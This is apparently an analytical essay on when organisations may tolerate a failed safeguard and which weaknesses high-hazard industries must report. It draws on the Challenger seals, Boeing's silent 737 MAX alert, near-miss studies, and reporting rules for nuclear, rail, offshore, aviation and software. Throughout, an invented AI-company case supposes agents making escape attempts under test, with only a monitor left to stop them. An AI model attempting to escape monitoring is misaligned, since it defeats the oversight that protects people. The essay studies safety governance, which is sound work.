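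The second ring made each of those decisions easier because managers could treat the burning as a fault in one of two layers, rather than having to argue that a partly burned seal was safe by itself. They could do this even when they had little reason to rely on the second ring.

### A silent alert on the 737 MAX

Boeing had a better argument for tolerating a fault in its 737 MAX airliner. The aircraft has two sensors that measure angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An alert on the pilots' display was supposed to light up if the readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing discovered in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service, that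 the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional dial. Fewer than 20 per cent of the aircraft had one.

Boeing reviewed the fault and decided it did not make the aircraft unsafe. The airspeed and altitude displays gave pilots the information they were meant to act on, and no procedure depended on the alert. The company postponed the repair until a software update in 2020. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed to the delay.

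Some employees wanted to warn pilots. One wrote in October 2017 that they needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague thought the fault was not a safety issue and preferred a routine notice to airlines. Boeing drafted the notice but never sent it. In August 2018 the company gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working. By that autumn about 200 aircraft were flying without a working alert.

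Boeing told the FAA about the alert only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The committee's staff place that briefing before Boeing's 6 November bulletin to operators, while AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) places it after. On either account, Boeing took about 15 months to tell the FAA. The bulletin listed the alert as a sign of faulty sensor data "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Airlines could infer from this that the alert depended on the dial, but not that Boeing had found a defect. Boeing gave a public explanation in May 2019, after press reports and a second crash, in Ethiopia, that killed 157 people.

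In both crashes, false angle-of-attack data triggered MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down. The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics had replaced the aircraft's left sensor with one that was off by 21 degrees, more than twice the alert's threshold. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by the House Committee's staff, concluded that the alert's absence left crews without valid information and contributed to a significant loss of situational awareness, but they did not conclude that the alert would have saved the aircraft.

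The alert might have mattered more on the previous flight. Another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the same bad sensor and kept control with the help of an off-duty pilot. Their displays warned that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but nothing identified the sensor as the cause. The committee's staff argue that a working alert could have led the crew, and then the mechanics, to the faulty sensor. This is plausible, though it assumes the crew would have reported the alert and the mechanics would have acted on it overnight. The captain reported problems after landing but left out the continuous stall warning.

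Two further reviews, by a company board in December 2018 and an FAA board in February 2019, also found no unsafe condition, and both boards knew about the first crash. In a May 2019 statement reproduced by ASDNews (2019), Boeing said that the alert provided "supplemental information only". The committee's staff did not dispute that the alert was not critical to safety, but they objected that Boeing had kept delivering aircraft with a part it knew did not work, without telling the pilots. The FAA added that every feature of an approved design has to work, whether or not safety requires it.

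NASA misjudged its backup. Boeing's judgement that the alert fault did not threaten safety is still defensible, but the company acted as though this meant nobody outside needed to know about the fault.

### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, tested whether a lucky escape makes people less careful, which investigations of cases that ended badly cannot show. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that ended in success, failure, or a near miss, where chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and clearly worse after a failure.

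In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had students make the decisions themselves, running a simulated Mars rover with estimates of possible wheel damage and a schedule of payoffs. Every student received data on failures, but only one group also read about near misses, and that group took more risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk from the risk people feel, and found that near misses lowered the felt risk.

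It can be rational to feel somewhat reassured after a monitor stops an escape attempt. Suppose a company thinks its monitor is equally likely to be a good one, which stops 95 per cent of escape attempts, or a poor one, which stops half. It should expect the monitor to stop the next attempt about 73 per cent of the time. After one successful stop, that figure should rise to about 80 per cent. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained their results, but concluded that people perceived less risk even though the risk had not necessarily fallen. The backup's condition also matters. If the monitor stopped the agent but crashed a second later, the event should reduce confidence in the monitor, as the scorched secondary ring should have reduced NASA's confidence in its backup.

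Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes the findings of *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011). After a near miss, both members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters chose less insurance than people who had not had one, and sometimes chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate.

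The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used three situations: a household facing a hurricane, a cruise in hurricane season, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Participants underestimated the danger and took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more inclined to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. One of their examples is a house that survives a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand. The owner can conclude that the house is safe there, or that only the trees saved it.

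An organisation can apply the same distinction to its reports. It can describe the same incident as "the monitor stopped the agent", which suggests resilience, or as "the block wasn't working and one control remained", which suggests vulnerability. Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that managers influence which interpretation prevails. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. NASA recorded few near misses in the period when the shuttle Columbia was lost, in 2003.

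All three papers share two authors, so they repeat the finding across settings but are not independent replications. A more important limit is that Tinsley and colleagues define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, and exclude last-minute rescues. In the dead block case, the protection came from a backup that somebody had designed and installed. People might have better grounds for feeling safe after that than after a lucky change in the weather, and they might also find it easier to convince themselves that they do. The experiments do not test which effect is stronger. A weakness that no event has exposed differs even more from what participants faced, because there was no escape from harm to interpret.

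### When tolerating a fault is reasonable

Redundancy exists so that a system can keep running when a part fails. The Shuttle's fail-safe rule required this, and the nuclear event scale INES rates the failure of one of four generators at zero. If an operator had to stop for every fault, adding a safeguard would make stoppages more frequent, because there would be more to break. A company might then install fewer safeguards or test them less often.

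Repairs can also cause damage, as happened in both cases, and anyone who insists on an immediate repair has to allow for that. The 737 MAX alert stopped working because of a software change that Boeing's supplier made in July 2015 to fix a different display fault. The change tied the alert to the optional dial. Boeing checked that the original fault had gone and accepted the software without noticing the side effect. At NASA, technicians checked the joints for leaks by forcing air into them, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. Raising the pressure made the check more reliable, but the commission found that the share of flights with damage to nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 per cent after one increase, and to 88 per cent after another.

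The two investigations are also a misleading sample, because commissions do not write long reports about successful flights. Engineers must have been right to tolerate many faults that a sound backup covered. An accident does not prove that tolerating the fault was unreasonable at the time.

NASA's tolerance of the weakness was unreasonable given what its staff already knew. They had tests showing that the second ring could fail in the same conditions in which the joint would need it, and they had declined the test that would have measured one ring alone. The leak check tested a ring only in a stationary joint, so it could not show whether the ring would keep its seal when the metal moved on a cold morning. A backup can justify waiting to fix a weakness only if someone has tested it under the demand it would face, with the first safeguard out of action.

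The backup also has to do the same job as the safeguard it covers for. The 737 MAX's airspeed and altitude warnings did appear on the flight to Jakarta, so Boeing's backup worked in the sense that the crew could see something was wrong. The missing alert would have shown them what it was. Boeing had assessed the alert as an aid to flying the aircraft, and its argument for relying on the backup was fairly strong for that purpose. But the alert had no obvious substitute for finding a faulty sensor before the next flight.

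An organisation that sets a limit in advance can discover that it was wrong. NASA had such a limit, a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, and the ring from April 1985 far exceeded it. Mulloy had an explanation and a remedy for the nozzle joint, but the remedy did nothing for the weak secondary seals elsewhere. Continuing to fly at that point is much harder to defend than accepting the first slight erosion in 1981. A deadline can serve the same purpose, but Boeing tied its deadline to the launch of a new model rather than to an estimate of how long pilots could safely do without the alert.

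In the invented case, the company could reasonably keep testing agents for a few days with only the monitor, if its staff had recently tried to get past the monitor with the block switched off and had agreed beforehand to stop the tests if the monitor missed a single attempt. It would still have to tell the people running the tests that they had one control instead of two. Boeing's engineers deliberately accepted an alert that stayed silent, then left pilots to assume that silence meant the sensors agreed.

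## Which safeguard weaknesses must high-hazard industries report?

Boeing decided on its own that the silent alert was not dangerous, then waited about 15 months to tell the FAA. The owner of an American nuclear plant has less discretion, because federal rules specify which weaknesses it must report even if nothing went wrong, and when a working backup exempts it from reporting. Railways, offshore platforms, aircraft and software have their own rules, which treat backups quite differently.

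### American nuclear plants

Two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations contain most of the reporting requirements. Section 50.72 requires a plant to phone the NRC's Operations Center within one, four or eight hours, depending on what happened. According to the NRC, these calls are for cases where it may have to act at once to protect the public, or needs accurate information to respond to public concern. Section 50.73 requires a written Licensee Event Report within 60 days of discovery. Both sections cover the three years before discovery, so a plant may have to report a fault that ended long before anyone noticed it.

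Section 50.73 covers conditions as well as events. The current text, *Licensee event report system* on eCFR (the government's online edition of the code), includes several criteria that a latent weakness could meet.

One condition that nuclear plants must report is that the plant, including its principal safety barriers, is "seriously degraded". Those barriers are the metal tubes around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse was a degraded barrier even though its lining held.

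A plant must also report an unanalysed condition that significantly degraded safety. Before a plant is licensed, its designers analyse how it would behave in a range of accidents, and a condition is unanalysed if it falls outside that analysis. Under the NRC's guidance, for example, a plant need not report small gas bubbles in its cooling systems if earlier analysis has shown them to be harmless, but it must report enough gas to interfere with cooling the core.

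The criterion closest to the dead network block covers any event or condition that could have prevented a safety function from working. The rule lists four such functions: shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, removing leftover heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. The criterion applies if the equipment could have failed to do its job, even if it was never called on. The cause can be a broken part, a design fault or a bad procedure.

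A separate clause of the rule requires a nuclear plant to report a single cause that disabled two independent trains of one safety system, or at least one train in each of several systems. A train is a complete set of equipment that does one job, such as a pump with its valves and power supply. A related clause covers a single cause that could have stopped trains in different systems from doing their jobs, but it excludes normal wear and any shared dependency that is an expected part of the approved design.

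Under the safety-function criterion, an operator need not report the failure of an individual component if redundant equipment in the same system was "operable and available" to do the job. Without this exemption, plants would have to report every loss of a spare pump to the NRC. The telephone rule, in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, contains the same exemption.

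The exemption applies only if the backup belonged to the same system and was in working order at the time, so a pump that was in pieces for maintenance does not count. It covers only one reporting criterion, and a failed component can still be reportable under another.

### One failed pump, then two

Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps, either of which could cool the reactor alone. Pump A fails its monthly test because a mechanic packed its bearing with the wrong grease, but Pump B works. The plant could still have cooled the reactor, and its safety analysis already assumes that one pump might fail, so the condition is not unanalysed. On these facts, the operator does not have to call the NRC or send it a report.

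Whether a weakness must be reported can depend on how long it lasted. A plant's licence includes Technical Specifications, which limit how long the plant may run with certain equipment out of action. Suppose the limit for one pump is three days. If the mechanic greased the bearing three weeks before the test and the pump could not have run since, the plant spent 18 days in a condition that its licence prohibited. This is a separate ground for a written report, even with a working backup.

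The operator may not know when the fault began. The NRC's handbook on applying both sections, *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, generally treats a fault found in a routine test as having begun at the time of the test, unless firm evidence shows that it began earlier. Plants therefore don't have to report guesses. But an operator who investigates a failed pump thoroughly may find evidence that makes the fault reportable, which a less thorough investigation would have missed.

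Now suppose pump B was out of service for four hours of maintenance during those three weeks, so that neither pump could have cooled the reactor during that time, although nobody knew it. The exemption no longer applies, and the operator must send a written report under the safety-function criterion. The operator does not have to telephone, because that criterion requires a call only for a condition that could have prevented the function "at the time of discovery", and pump B was back in service by then.

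If the mechanic used the same grease in both pumps and both have seized, the operator must phone the regulator within eight hours and send a written report within 60 days. Two criteria require the written report, because the plant lost a safety function and one cause disabled two trains. The licence would probably also require a shutdown, and the operator must make a separate call within four hours of starting a required shutdown.

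The grease might instead have disabled one pump in the cooling system and one in another safety system, while the backup pump in each kept working. The operator would have to send a written report even though both systems could still do their jobs, because a mistake that has affected two systems may well have affected a third.

| What the operator finds (invented case) | Telephone call about the pumps | Written report |
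|---|---|---|
| Pump A failed today and pump B was available | No | No |
| Pump A had been dead for three weeks, against a limit of three days | No | Within 60 days |
| The same, and pump B was out for four of those hours but now works | No | Within 60 days |
| The same grease disabled both pumps | Within 8 hours | Within 60 days |
| The same grease disabled one pump in each of two safety systems | No | Within 60 days |

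Under such a rule, the AI company whose network block was not working could not easily claim the exemption. The wrong entry was a configuration error, not a component failure, and the monitor was a different kind of control, not a second block. Even if the company called the monitor redundant equipment, it would have to know that the monitor was working for the whole three months. If the two controls shared a faulty file, the common-cause criteria would also apply.

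When a written report is due, the operator must assess in it whether other equipment could have performed the failed equipment's function. The operator must also explain how staff discovered each failure, estimate how long a failed train took to return to service after discovery, and mention any similar events it knows of at the same plant. Readers can then check the claim that a backup was available, which they can't do if that claim excused the operator from reporting.

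Factories that make nuclear fuel must report safeguard failures based on how many safeguards remain. In the version of the rule that FindLaw reproduces, they must report within an hour if no "items relied on for safety" remain available and reliable. They have the same deadline if only one such item has remained to prevent an accidental chain reaction for more than eight hours. The dead block closely fits this second condition, since only one control remained for three months. An operator can apply the rule by counting the controls and tracking the time, without estimating how often the last control fails.

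A weakness can also begin with a supplier. Part 21 of the same code applies to both plants and companies that supply safety equipment. It covers defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. A company normally has 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect. Once a director or responsible officer learns that the defect is reportable, the company has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to follow up in writing. If a supplier cannot evaluate the defect itself, it must inform its customers so that they can evaluate it. A plant can also report a defect through an event report, and the NRC's *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* collects these reports where other plants can find them. If the wrong grease had left the factory in a correctly labeled tin, every plant that bought it would learn of the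 defect through Part 21 reporting.

### Why the NRC narrowed the duty in 2000

Until 2001 a plant also had to report any condition outside its design basis, which is the set of functions its equipment has to perform, with the values and limits the designers worked to. This could include discrepancies that put nobody in more danger. For example, the design documents might give a pump's flow as 100 litres a second, while a test measures 97 and the worst accident needs 80.

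The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) changed this with effect from 23 January 2001. It dropped the design-basis criterion and kept the one for unanalysed conditions that significantly degrade safety. The NRC wanted fewer reports of events with little or no safety significance. Operators also now have 60 days to submit written reports, up from the 30 days described in the NRC's *Production and utilization facilities; domestic licensing*, an early notice of the planned changes.

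Although the amendment relaxed some rules, a condition outside the design basis is still reportable if it meets another criterion. The NRC also added the clause on a single cause that could affect trains in different systems. NRC staff explained that such a cause had enough general significance to deserve a report, but would not be reportable under the existing criteria if no single system had lost its function.

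The old criterion had the advantage that operators could apply it by comparing the plant with its documents. The new one depends on the word "significantly", and first judgements about significance can be badly wrong. The sump fault at Davis-Besse looked minor until analysts combined it with the corroded lid. The safety-function criterion would still catch that fault, because it applies whenever the emergency cooling could have failed, regardless of how likely that was. So the narrower rule probably misses few faults that could disable a whole safety function, but it misses more of the false assumptions whose importance nobody has yet worked out.

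The dead block is partly a case of this last kind, because the company's safety report described two controls and the test machines had only one. A design-basis criterion would have made the mismatch reportable on the day the engineer found it, but the present wording would let the company first debate for some weeks whether it was significant.

### What has changed since

As of July 2026, the NRC had last amended section 50.73 in 2007 and section 50.72 in 2023. A larger revision is under way and could affect the telephone calls in particular.

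In 2018 the nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to drop immediate calls about nonemergency events. The NRC (2021) agreed to consider whether the calls were an unnecessary burden, and whether it could cut those whose safety benefit did not justify the burden. In June 2024, *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024) asked the commissioners to let the staff publish a draft. According to the NRC's slides on the project, *50.72 Proposed Rule*, the draft would have eliminated the eight-hour call about conditions that could have prevented a safety function. It would have kept the calls about seriously degraded barriers and unanalysed conditions, with new guidance.

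Under that draft, an operator with two seized pumps might not have had to report the loss of the safety function by telephone, although it would still have had to file the 60-day report and give notice of a required shutdown. The argument for the change is that the NRC stations its own inspectors at every plant, and they would normally learn of the failure long before any report arrived. However, other plants and the public would not, and NRC staff warned that dropping some of the calls "could unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events and make its work less open.

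By February 2026 the NRC had merged the project into a wider revision under Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to modernise its rules. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the proposal for 7 May and the final rule for 23 November, but the proposal came out only in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the proposal would update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events, clarify those for reporting defects, and reduce routine reporting. The public has 30 days to comment after official publication, so a final rule in November looks optimistic. The existing duties apply until there is a final rule.

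The criteria for degraded barriers and unanalysed conditions seem fairly likely to be kept. The 2024 draft retained them, and Part 53, the NRC's new rules for advanced reactors, requires an eight-hour call for both (eCFR). The eight-hour call about a lost safety function, which would cover a control that did not work, is more likely to be dropped.

### British railways: protected and unprotected failures

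Railway engineers design signals to turn red when a fault occurs, such as a broken circuit. Trains then stop, which is a nuisance but not a danger. Engineers call this a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure leaves trains with less protection than the signalling should give them, such as when a signal shows green but the track ahead is occupied.

British practice then divides wrong-side failures into protected and unprotected. A failure is protected if another part of the signalling still provided an acceptable level of protection, and unprotected if nothing did. For example, if the red lamp in a signal burns out, a driver could miss the instruction to stop, but the failure is protected if a circuit detects the dead lamp and holds the previous signal at red.

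An unprotected failure caused the 1988 accident at Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people. A technician rewiring a signal had left an old wire in place with one end still attached. The wire did no harm for two weeks, until further work in the same equipment room moved it into contact with a terminal. Current from the wire then stopped a signal from turning red behind a train, and the next train ran into the first.

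Under this classification, signal engineers grade a protected failure but still record it as a wrong-side failure, whereas an American plant with one seized pump may not have to report it to the regulator. Grading a failure also requires a judgement about how good the backup was. On the invented case's figures, an AI company that relied on its monitor alone would expect 2.5 escapes a year, which it would struggle to call an acceptable level of protection.

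The legal duty to report uses a different test. Under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, a railway must report a signalling failure that endangered trains or had the potential to. It must notify the Office of Rail and Road, the safety regulator, without delay and send a report within ten days. It could be argued that a failure covered by a backup had no such potential, or that it did, because on another day the backup might not have been there. A rule for any industry would be clearer if it specified whether to take the backup into account when judging potential.

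### Offshore oil and gas: losing the safeguard is the event

The European Union wrote its offshore safety law, Directive 2013/30/EU, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The law focuses on "safety and environmental critical elements", which are parts of an installation that exist to prevent or limit a major accident, or whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to one. The definition expressly includes computer programs. Fire pumps, gas detectors, shutdown valves and lifeboats can also qualify.

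An operator must identify these elements in advance and have an independent verifier check them. Implementing Regulation 1112/2014 lists the failure of a critical element as a reportable matter, alongside gas leaks, collisions and deaths. The reporting form covers elements that failed in an incident and those that the verifier found lost or unavailable and in need of immediate repair. A gas detector that the verifier finds out of service can therefore be reportable even if no gas has leaked.

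The operator has ten working days to report to the national authority. If a danger is serious enough to require special measures, such as suspending the work, the operator must tell the authority about those measures within 24 hours. National authorities send yearly summaries to the European Commission and publish them so that other operators and the public can see how often each kind of safeguard fails.

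The form has no exemption for a working backup, but backups probably still affect what operators report. A platform with four fire pumps may not need to repair one of them immediately, and an operator could reasonably treat the repair as routine maintenance. The word "immediate" gives operators less discretion than "significant" does, because a company that stopped work to fix something within the hour can hardly say afterwards that the repair was not urgent.

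The offshore design settles much of the argument about seriousness early. The operator lists its critical safeguards before anything fails, when it has no embarrassing discovery to minimise, and somebody independent checks the work. An AI company whose safety report cites a network block and a monitor has in effect already written such a list. The design can miss a safeguard that nobody thought to include.

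### Aviation: a list of dangers and a broader duty

In the United States, aircraft manufacturers must report a failure, malfunction or defect that has resulted in any of the 13 kinds of occurrence listed in section 21.3 of the federal aviation regulations. These include fires caused by a system failure, engine failures, and the failure of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument during the same operation. Manufacturers must also report a defect in a product that has left their quality system if it could result in one of these occurrences. This second duty applies before anything has happened in flight, so it covers latent weaknesses.

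The manufacturer must report to the FAA within 24 hours, with an allowance for weekends and holidays. The 24 hours start only when the manufacturer has determined that a reportable failure or defect exists, so a company that takes a long time to decide can still meet the deadline.

The list already accounts for backups, entry by entry, so a manufacturer doesn't have to assess its own each time something fails. Some failures, such as an engine failure, must be reported even if the aircraft has another engine. Others must be reported only if more than one system is lost. For example, the list includes the complete failure of two hydraulic systems in one flight, but not the complete failure of one.

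A fixed list is easy to apply, but it covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. Boeing's silent alert, which should have warned of disagreement between two sensors, does not obviously match any of the 13 entries. Once Boeing had concluded that the other displays gave pilots what they needed, it could reasonably argue that section 21.3 did not require a report.

The EU's aviation rule, Regulation 376/2014, is much wider than the American nuclear regulator's, which treats a surviving pump as a reason not to report. The EU regulation defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers people or an aircraft, or that could if nobody corrected it. Reporting is mandatory for occurrences that may represent a significant risk, and a companion regulation from 2015 gives a long list of them. For aircraft in operation, the list includes the loss of a system and, separately, the loss of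 a system's redundancy. A crew that loses one of two hydraulic systems may therefore have to report it even if they landed safely using the other.

The same list includes faults in an indication system that mislead the crew. An airline that discovered the silent alert would have had to consider that entry, although a missing warning fits it less well than a false one. For designers, the list includes any defect that may result in an unsafe condition, and Boeing's conclusion would again have mattered in deciding whether that entry applied.

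Pilots, engineers, controllers and others named in the regulation must report an occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the organisation's analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Because the analysis is due later, nobody has to finish an investigation before reporting. The regulation also requires a voluntary channel for hazards that the mandatory list leaves out. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for aviation.

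### Software: exploitation first

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from operating systems to baby monitors. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their products, but only once it is being actively exploited. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it to get into a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, on a similar timetable but with a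 month for the final report.

A manufacturer that finds a serious vulnerability before any attacker does has no duty under this provision to report it to the authorities, although it may do so voluntarily. It must fix the vulnerability, and once the Act's main requirements apply in December 2027, it will generally have to publish information about vulnerabilities it has fixed. The reporting duty does not depend directly on whether a backup was in place. If an attacker exploits a vulnerability in one layer and another layer stops the attack from going further, the vulnerability may still be reportable.

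Requiring reports only after a weakness is exploited is easier to defend in software than in a nuclear plant, because reports of unfixed vulnerabilities can help attackers, who would have good reason to target a central collection of them. Volume is another reason, since researchers and companies catalogue tens of thousands of new software vulnerabilities a year. The drawback is that, under the Act, two companies can find the same kind of weakness in the same month without either having to tell an authority that could have warned the other.

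NIS2, an EU directive on the security of essential services such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure, requires organisations to report significant incidents. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. An incident can be significant if it could have caused severe disruption, even if it caused none. The directive defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not happen. Reporting near misses is voluntary, and an organisation that reports one takes on no extra obligations.

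A successful backup can therefore make reporting voluntary when it would otherwise have been mandatory. A company may have to report an attack that gets through its outer defences and does some damage. If its inner defences stop the same attack, the company learns just as much about the weakness in the outer ones but does not have to report it. Mandatory reporting is even less likely to cover a weakness that no attacker has exploited.

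### The clock and the audience

The starting point of a deadline matters as much as its length. An offshore operator's deadline runs from the event, a nuclear plant's deadline for an event report runs from discovery, and an American aircraft manufacturer's runs from its own conclusion that the defect is reportable. Only discovery works well as a starting point for a weakness like the dead block, which involved no event and whose importance was unclear for a while. A company can easily meet a deadline that runs from its own conclusion, because it controls when it reaches one.

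Most of these rules send the first report to an authority instead of the public. The NRC then publishes most event reports, offshore authorities publish totals, and software authorities may withhold details while a vulnerability is still dangerous. The nuclear and offshore rules also show that it is workable to legally require operators to report safeguards that failed without causing an accident, at least where an operator can say in advance what the safeguard is for.

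| Regime | Trigger | Treatment of backups | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, sections 50.72 and 50.73 | Degraded barrier, significant unanalysed condition, possible loss of a safety function, or common cause | Excuse a single component failure under the safety-function criterion only | Up to 8 hours by telephone for some conditions; 60 days in writing | NRC |
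| British rail signalling | Failure that endangered trains or had the potential to | Engineers grade the failure as protected or unprotected; the effect on the legal duty is arguable | Without delay; report within 10 days | Office of Rail and Road |
| EU offshore oil and gas | Failure of a safety-critical element, including one found unavailable and in need of immediate repair | No express exemption | 10 working days | National authority |
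| US aircraft manufacturers, section 21.3 | Defect that caused, or could cause, a listed occurrence | Built into the list; some entries require more than one loss | 24 hours after the manufacturer's determination | FAA |
| EU aviation, Regulation 376/2014 | Listed occurrence that may pose a significant risk | Loss of redundancy is itself on the list | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 for the organisation | Employer, then the authority |
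| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | No express exemption | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National response team and ENISA |
| EU NIS2 directive | Significant incident; near misses are voluntary | A backup that stops the harm can make reporting voluntary | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | National response team or authority |

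## Does reporting improve safety, and what makes people report candidly?

Legislators who require companies to report failed safeguards expect the reports to prevent accidents. For that to happen, reports have to reveal hazards that somebody would otherwise have missed, the organisation has to fix those hazards, and the fixes have to reduce accidents. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and airlines. There is fairly good evidence that reports reveal hazards and weaker evidence that organisations fix them. The evidence on whether accidents fall is hard to interpret.

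### Finding hazards

Hospital reporting systems collect much more than accidents. *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* (Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 41 studies covering 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals in 17 countries. Where the studies recorded consequences, 22 per cent of the reports involved harm to a patient and 0.4 per cent a death. The scale used in the review includes a grade for circumstances that could cause an error but have not yet done so, and a hospital's equivalent of the dead network block would belong in that grade.

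However, the reports cover some hazards better than others. In the studies that recorded reporters' professions, nurses submitted 84 per cent of reports and doctors 5 per cent. Nurses provide most front-line care, but Goekcimen and colleagues warn that hazards in doctors' own work may be underrepresented. Staff may also report a wrong dose more readily than a wrong diagnosis, which often becomes apparent only later. An AI company would have a similar gap if its testers reported odd behaviour by agents but the engineers who maintain the network reported nothing.

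Reporting can be nearly complete when many people can see the same event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of these reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent. A bird strike tends to leave a dent or a carcass for others to notice, but the dead block left no such evidence, so the company's knowledge of it depended on one engineer.

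A hazard can also go unnoticed among too many reports. According to the magazine New Energy World, an organisation of 3,000 people might collect between 2,000 and 10,000 near-miss reports a year. Tony Gower-Jones, a safety specialist it interviewed, said most are of little or no value on their own, such as a report that somebody left a gate open. At 10,000 a year, staff would have to read about 27 reports a day to find the one about a wrong network rule. Airlines employ flight safety investigators to do this kind of sorting. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* says one of their main jobs is assessing brief reports of minor incidents and near misses.

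### Fixing what the reports reveal

Only 15 of the 41 hospital studies described what anyone did in response to the reports. Thirteen gave examples, 118 in total, which Goekcimen and colleagues graded partly by how much each relied on people remembering to do the right thing. They rated 27 per cent of the actions strong, 42 per cent intermediate and 31 per cent weak. They considered barcode checks on medicines strong and asking a second nurse to check the settings of an intravenous pump weak. For the dead block, a weak action would be an email reminding engineers to check the rule. A strong one would be a program that tries to open an outside connection before every test and cancels the test if the connection opens.

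The review also cites a Finnish analysis of 16,019 reports from a database used by more than 200 health and social care organisations. Only 2.7 per cent of the reports (about 430) led to written recommendations for preventing a repeat. *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management* (Caroccini, Gonçalves and Bohomol, 2026) examined reports of serious incidents and deaths in Brazil. Informal guidance was the most prominent improvement action aimed at staff. Institutions filed about half of the reports more than 30 days after the event.

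These figures probably understate what hospitals did. Some studies may not mention repairs because they were about something else, and one repair can deal with hundreds of similar reports. Staff also fix things without writing a recommendation, as the engineer could have done with the network rule. Still, seeing few repairs can make staff report less. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a commentary on patient safety research, argues that health services collect too much data and do too little with it, and that the apparent lack of progress probably discourages staff from reporting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (Beecham, Brady and colleagues, 2025) lists lack of feedback among the problems that persist despite electronic systems.

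The same uncertainty exists in other industries. Haas, Demich and McGuire did a case study of an American company that produces sand, gravel or crushed stone. In *Learning from Workers' Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management*, they write that most companies require near-miss reports, but that it is unclear how the reports influence later controls or whether they have any value.

### Do accidents fall?

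Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke (1999) discussed the chemical industry's experience with near-miss data in *The Importance of Near Miss Reporting to Further Improve Safety Performance*. Their best-known example is the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro, where injuries that kept people off work fell as near-miss reports increased. Advocates of reporting often cite this result, but it compares a company with its own past, and other things may have changed too. Managers who start asking for near-miss reports are also likely to spend more on training, inspection and equipment. Injury figures also depend on reporting, and workers may report fewer injuries if they learn that managers welcome near-miss reports but dislike injury reports. Simon Cooling, who studied a large British company, criticises earlier research more generally for showing that accidents fell as near-miss reports rose, without establishing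 why.

The airline study is better designed. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analysed American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method for event counts that in effect compares each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines, such as one always having been more careful, cannot explain the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the possible danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of significant danger.

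Some of the improvement may not come from the airline's own learning, because the airline might have replaced old aircraft or changed its training in the same years, and regulators often intervene after an accident. But the finding agrees with Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, in which people relaxed after a near miss unless it looked like a near-disaster. The dead block gave even less warning than the near misses from which airlines failed to learn, so the engineer's colleagues may well ignore a report that mentions only a corrected configuration error.

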